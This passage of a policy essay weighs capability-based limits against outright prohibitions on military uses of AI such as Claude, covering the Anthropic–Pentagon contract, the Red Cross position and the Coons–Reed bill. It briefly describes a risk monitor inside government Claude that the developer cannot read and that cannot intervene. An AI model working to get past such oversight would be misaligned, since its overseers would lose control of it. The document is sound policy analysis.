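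The limit existed only in the contract, and Anthropic also had no way to detect a violation because it can't see the military's prompts. A monitor inside the government version of Claude scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the monitor can't intervene.

The two sides could have written a better clause. For example, they could have agreed to let Claude select military vehicles in a defined stretch of desert once the whole weapon had met 3,000 varied civilian vehicles in tests without attacking one. The Pentagon could have run the tests and reported only the number of wrongful attacks, without revealing classified details. Such a clause would have addressed part of Hegseth's complaint, because Anthropic would have had no discretion after signing. Commanders would have known in advance what was allowed, without having to telephone the company during an operation.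 The clause would not have satisfied a Pentagon that rejected every restriction beyond the law, and nobody knows whether Anthropic would have signed it.

### Arguments about capability-based limits

The great advantage of a capability-based limit is that people can test it. If a developer thinks a model is too dangerous for some task and a general disagrees, they can count the model's mistakes. The limit also allows uses that would save lives. For example, if a drone recognises ambulances better than a tired operator does, it would spare people the operator might have killed.

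Supporters add that people can accept this kind of limit without agreeing on morality. A pacifist and a general can both accept that a drone is not ready if it attacks one in every 50 civilian vehicles. That agreement lasts only until the drone passes, when the pacifist will still object and the general will want to use it. Choosing the pass mark also takes a moral judgement about how much risk to civilians a military advantage can justify. But an argument about whether the figure should be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000 is narrower than one about whether machines may kill, and the two sides have a better chance of settling it.

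Nobody has agreed on those figures, which is a reason to set them. Aviation regulators also began with rough estimates. A buyer could also require a weapon to make fewer wrongful attacks than trained soldiers do in the same conditions, as Waymo compares its cars with human drivers. The military would then have to measure how often soldiers attack the wrong target, which might be useful in itself.

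The developer's ignorance of the battlefield is a harder problem. Anthropic knows how Claude was trained and where it tends to fail, but the Pentagon knows the terrain, the enemy and the rest of the weapon, so neither can complete the evidence alone. The developer can state the conditions it has tested, and the military can show that the planned use falls inside them or run new tests where it doesn't. This arrangement requires some trust, and the two sides had very little by late February.

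Whoever tests a model may want a particular result. The armed services have this conflict of interest, and so does the developer, which earns money if its model passes, although it also bears some of the blame if the model later kills the wrong people. The usual remedy is an independent tester, as when a separate firm locked IDx's software and held its trial data. The Pentagon has an office for independent testing, but Hegseth cut it to 30 civilians, so this remedy is weaker in 2026 than it would have been two years earlier.

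Critics also complain that a limit of this kind stops applying as models improve. If mistakes were the only objection, the limit should be lifted once a model passed, and keeping it would cause needless deaths. The complaint is stronger when a lower error rate leads to heavier use. Suppose a drone's rate of wrongful attacks falls from 1 in 1,000 encounters to 1 in 10,000, and commanders respond by using it a hundred times as often. The drone would then attack ten times as many civilians in total, even though each encounter is ten times safer. Whoever sets the limit can address this by capping both the rate and the expected number of wrongful attacks per year.

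Models have improved quickly since Amodei wrote his statement in February. If Anthropic wants to keep the restriction on grounds of reliability, it should test current models and be able to say how they perform.

### Arguments about prohibitions

A prohibition can cover harms that aren't mistakes. If a government used Claude to track every critic of the president, and Claude identified each one correctly, its measured reliability would be perfect. Some people likewise object to autonomous killing however well the machine performs, because they believe a person should make any decision to kill and answer for it afterwards.

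This belief may be widespread. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons* cites an advocacy group's poll in which 75% of Americans agreed that decisions to use lethal force in war should involve meaningful human judgment. But some of them may only distrust today's machines, and would change their minds if the machines became more accurate. A poll could separate them from people who would still want human judgment by asking respondents to assume that the machine makes fewer mistakes than a soldier.

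Prohibitions can also be simpler to check. An inspector can find out whether a person approved each strike by looking for the approvals, without running thousands of trials. But those approvals may mean little if the person had only a minute or so for each target. Limits on analysts' workload would help only if they made analysts catch more errors, and testers would have to measure that, so the prohibition would then depend on measured performance too. The surveillance ban in Anthropic's contract was no easier to enforce than the weapons limit, because Anthropic couldn't see either kind of use.

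The third argument is that testing cannot show that an AI system is safe enough for some decisions. Suppose a country would accept a 1% chance of a mistaken nuclear launch over a century, or about 1 in 10,000 per year. By the 3/n rule, an AI system would have to operate for 30,000 years without a mistaken launch to show that it met this target. Simulated alerts could run much faster, but nobody knows what mixture of sensor faults, false warnings and enemy deception a real crisis would contain. Littlewood and Strigini's doubts about testing airliner software also apply here, where there is far less data and the consequences of failure are far worse.

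Human leaders haven't passed such a test either. Roughly 80 years without a mistaken launch rules out only a rate of mistaken launches above about 1 in 27 per year. There is therefore no proof that people are safer, and a ban on AI launch decisions has to rest on a preference for a risk countries have lived with over one they can't measure, and on the belief that a person should be responsible for such a decision. Those are good reasons when a mistake could kill millions and nobody would get a chance to learn from it.

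The main drawback of a prohibition is that it may forbid the safer option. If a supervised weapon wrongly attacks civilians in 5 of every 1,000 engagements and an unsupervised one does so in 2, banning the unsupervised weapon means three more wrongful attacks per 1,000. Supporters of a ban can reply that the evidence will seldom be so clear, especially against an enemy who adapts. They can also say that permission would change how often countries fight, since a government that risks fewer of its own soldiers may be more willing to use force. Both replies are reasonable predictions, but evidence could prove them wrong. People who would keep the ban even then need to argue that human responsibility is worth the extra deaths. Many people accept a similar tradeoff when they insist on human judges.

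A prohibition can also stay in force after the reasons for it no longer apply. For example, a rule written because cameras failed at night may remain long after the cameras improve. Lawmakers can reduce this risk by stating their reasons and setting a date on which the rule lapses unless they renew it. The rule is still a prohibition, because no test result lifts it automatically. One advantage of a prohibition over a vague reliability limit is that someone has to argue openly for changing the rule to lift it, whereas an official who can waive a limit on "sufficient" evidence may do so without the public hearing about it.

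For mistakes that testers can count, a limit tied to measured reliability is easier to defend, provided that it states the measurement. If a developer bans a use as unreliable without defining reliability, the ban has the weaknesses of both kinds of limit, because no one can test it and the developer can't defend it on principle when the model improves.

### The Red Cross position

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, combined the two kinds of limit in its 2021 position on autonomous weapons. It asked governments to adopt two bans and a set of restrictions.

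One ban proposed by the Red Cross would cover weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. In practice this is a capability-based limit, because engineers could move a weapon out of the banned group by learning to predict what it does. As is usual with such limits, the Red Cross gives no figure for "sufficiently". A figure could be based on a red team's success rate or the error in forecasts of a weapon's behaviour.

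The other ban would cover weapons that target people. The Red Cross supports it mainly on ethical grounds, because it objects to letting sensors and software make life-and-death decisions, and even a perfect record would not answer that objection. It also has legal concerns, such as whether a machine can recognise a soldier who is wounded or trying to surrender, which better machines might resolve. Only someone who supports the ban purely for the legal reasons should be willing to reconsider it if a weapon proved able to recognise such soldiers.

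The Red Cross would allow other autonomous weapons within limits on their targets, area, duration and scale, mostly away from civilians and with a person able to intervene. These conditions define an operational envelope. They also make testing easier, because a weapon that attacks only missiles over open sea for ten minutes will encounter far fewer kinds of situations than one that hunts vehicles around a town for a week.

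### The Coons–Reed bill

On June 8, two Democratic senators, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, introduced a bill to write a similar mixture into US law. *Ranking Members Coons, Reed introduce bill to require human safeguards* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2026) links the bill to the Pentagon's attempts to blacklist companies that insisted on safeguards. In *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026*, Coons and Reed (2026) warn that the United States could lose its advantage to China and Russia if it moves too slowly. The bill would make it Pentagon policy to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI as far as practicable, under rigorous human oversight.

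The text of the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026) contains several kinds of limit.

| Provision | Kind of limit | What would lift it |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews before development and before fielding | Capability-based | Verification by an under secretary, to a "sufficient standard" |
| Ban on using AI for the decision to launch a nuclear weapon | Prohibition | Another statute |
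| Ban on tracking or targeting people in the US without a warrant | Prohibition | Another statute, though it already exempts activities that follow "applicable provisions of law" |
| Ban on autonomous lethal force without "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Mixed | Depends on the meaning of "appropriate" |
| Exemption for weapons without continuous supervision | Capability-based, with a political veto | A finding that the weapon is safer and more reliable, and no objection from Congress |

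Each verification would last three years. The bill would also require reviews for weapons that the Pentagon had already reviewed or exempted under its own directive, unless one of the bill's exceptions applied. An expiry date is clearly better than open-ended approval, because the enemy, the data and the way soldiers use a weapon all change. But three years is a long time for an AI model, and a "substantially similar variant" of a verified system, which the bill doesn't define, would count as verified too. Anthropic can't patch a finished Claude model and has to train a replacement, which may have the same name and design but make different mistakes. The bill separately requires appropriate tests after later changes to a system, which would cover some of this gap. It would be safer for verification to lapse after three years or when the model changes, whichever comes first.

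The bill bans lethal force without "appropriate levels of human judgment". It defines two "levels of human judgment" according to how dangerous a weapon's failure would be. A weapon is at level 1 if its failure would pose little or no risk to life and at level 2 if the risk is moderate or high. The definition does not specify what a person must do at either level, such as approve each target or watch a screen, so the ban leaves the Pentagon much of the discretion it already has.

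The surveillance ban has a similar weakness. Amodei complained that the government can legally buy detailed records about Americans, and an exemption for lawful activities might allow those purchases to continue.

### The exemption for safer weapons

One provision would let the Pentagon field a weapon that nobody continuously monitors. The defense secretary would have to review the weapon and find it "safer and more reliable" for its intended use than verified alternatives under continuous human supervision. The secretary would then notify the congressional defense committees, and any one of them could block the exemption by objecting within 30 days. The exemption addresses the complaint that a ban may forbid the safer option. According to Axios' *Dems introduce bill for "responsible" defense AI* (2026), a memo about the bill describes its human oversight requirement as lasting "until AI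 systems achieve a reliability threshold".

The threshold in the text compares the unsupervised weapon with a supervised one, so it would be easy to meet if the supervised weapon were mediocre. Demonstrating a difference would also take a lot of evidence. If the supervised weapon wrongly attacked 2 in 1,000 of the civilian vehicles it met and the unsupervised one attacked 1 in 1,000, testers would need about 18,500 encounters with each weapon for an 80% chance of demonstrating that difference with 95% confidence. The supervised trials would need real crews under the fatigue, alarms and time pressure of combat, because an unusually slow or badly trained crew would make the unsupervised weapon look better than it is. Without a required confidence level, a secretary could base the finding on a few dozen trials in which the unsupervised weapon happened to do well.

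The drafting also seems to remove safeguards from the weapons that need them most. Exempt weapons would not be subject to the bill's autonomy policy or its review and oversight requirements. Read literally, this removes the three-year expiry, so the finding could last indefinitely even if a better supervised weapon came along. It also removes the requirement that operators be able to switch off a system that misbehaves. The rules on independent testing, including monitoring for changes that call for new tests, cover only systems subject to the policy, so they would not apply to exempt weapons either.

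The sponsors may not have intended this, and a short amendment could fix it by exempting these weapons only from the duty of continuous supervision. The finding would then lapse after three years, like any other verification, and the secretary would have to repeat the comparison using the weapon's record in service and the best supervised alternative then available.

The prohibitions would still apply to exempt weapons. No finding of superior reliability would let an AI system decide to launch a nuclear weapon. An unsupervised drone would have to incorporate "appropriate levels of human judgment", and a commander might meet that requirement by choosing the area, the time and the type of target before launch. The committees' veto is another limit that doesn't depend on measurement, because the bill doesn't require the committees to give a reason. Members who thought a weapon's use was wrong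 could block it even if it had passed every test.

The bill, S. 4707, has advanced mainly through an annual defence bill. PolicyRisk's legislative tracker, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, lists S. 4707 itself as introduced. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved the defence bill on June 10, and that its provisions on autonomous weapons and AI largely follow Coons and Reed's text. After the committee vote, those provisions still had to pass the full Senate and the House and be signed by the president.
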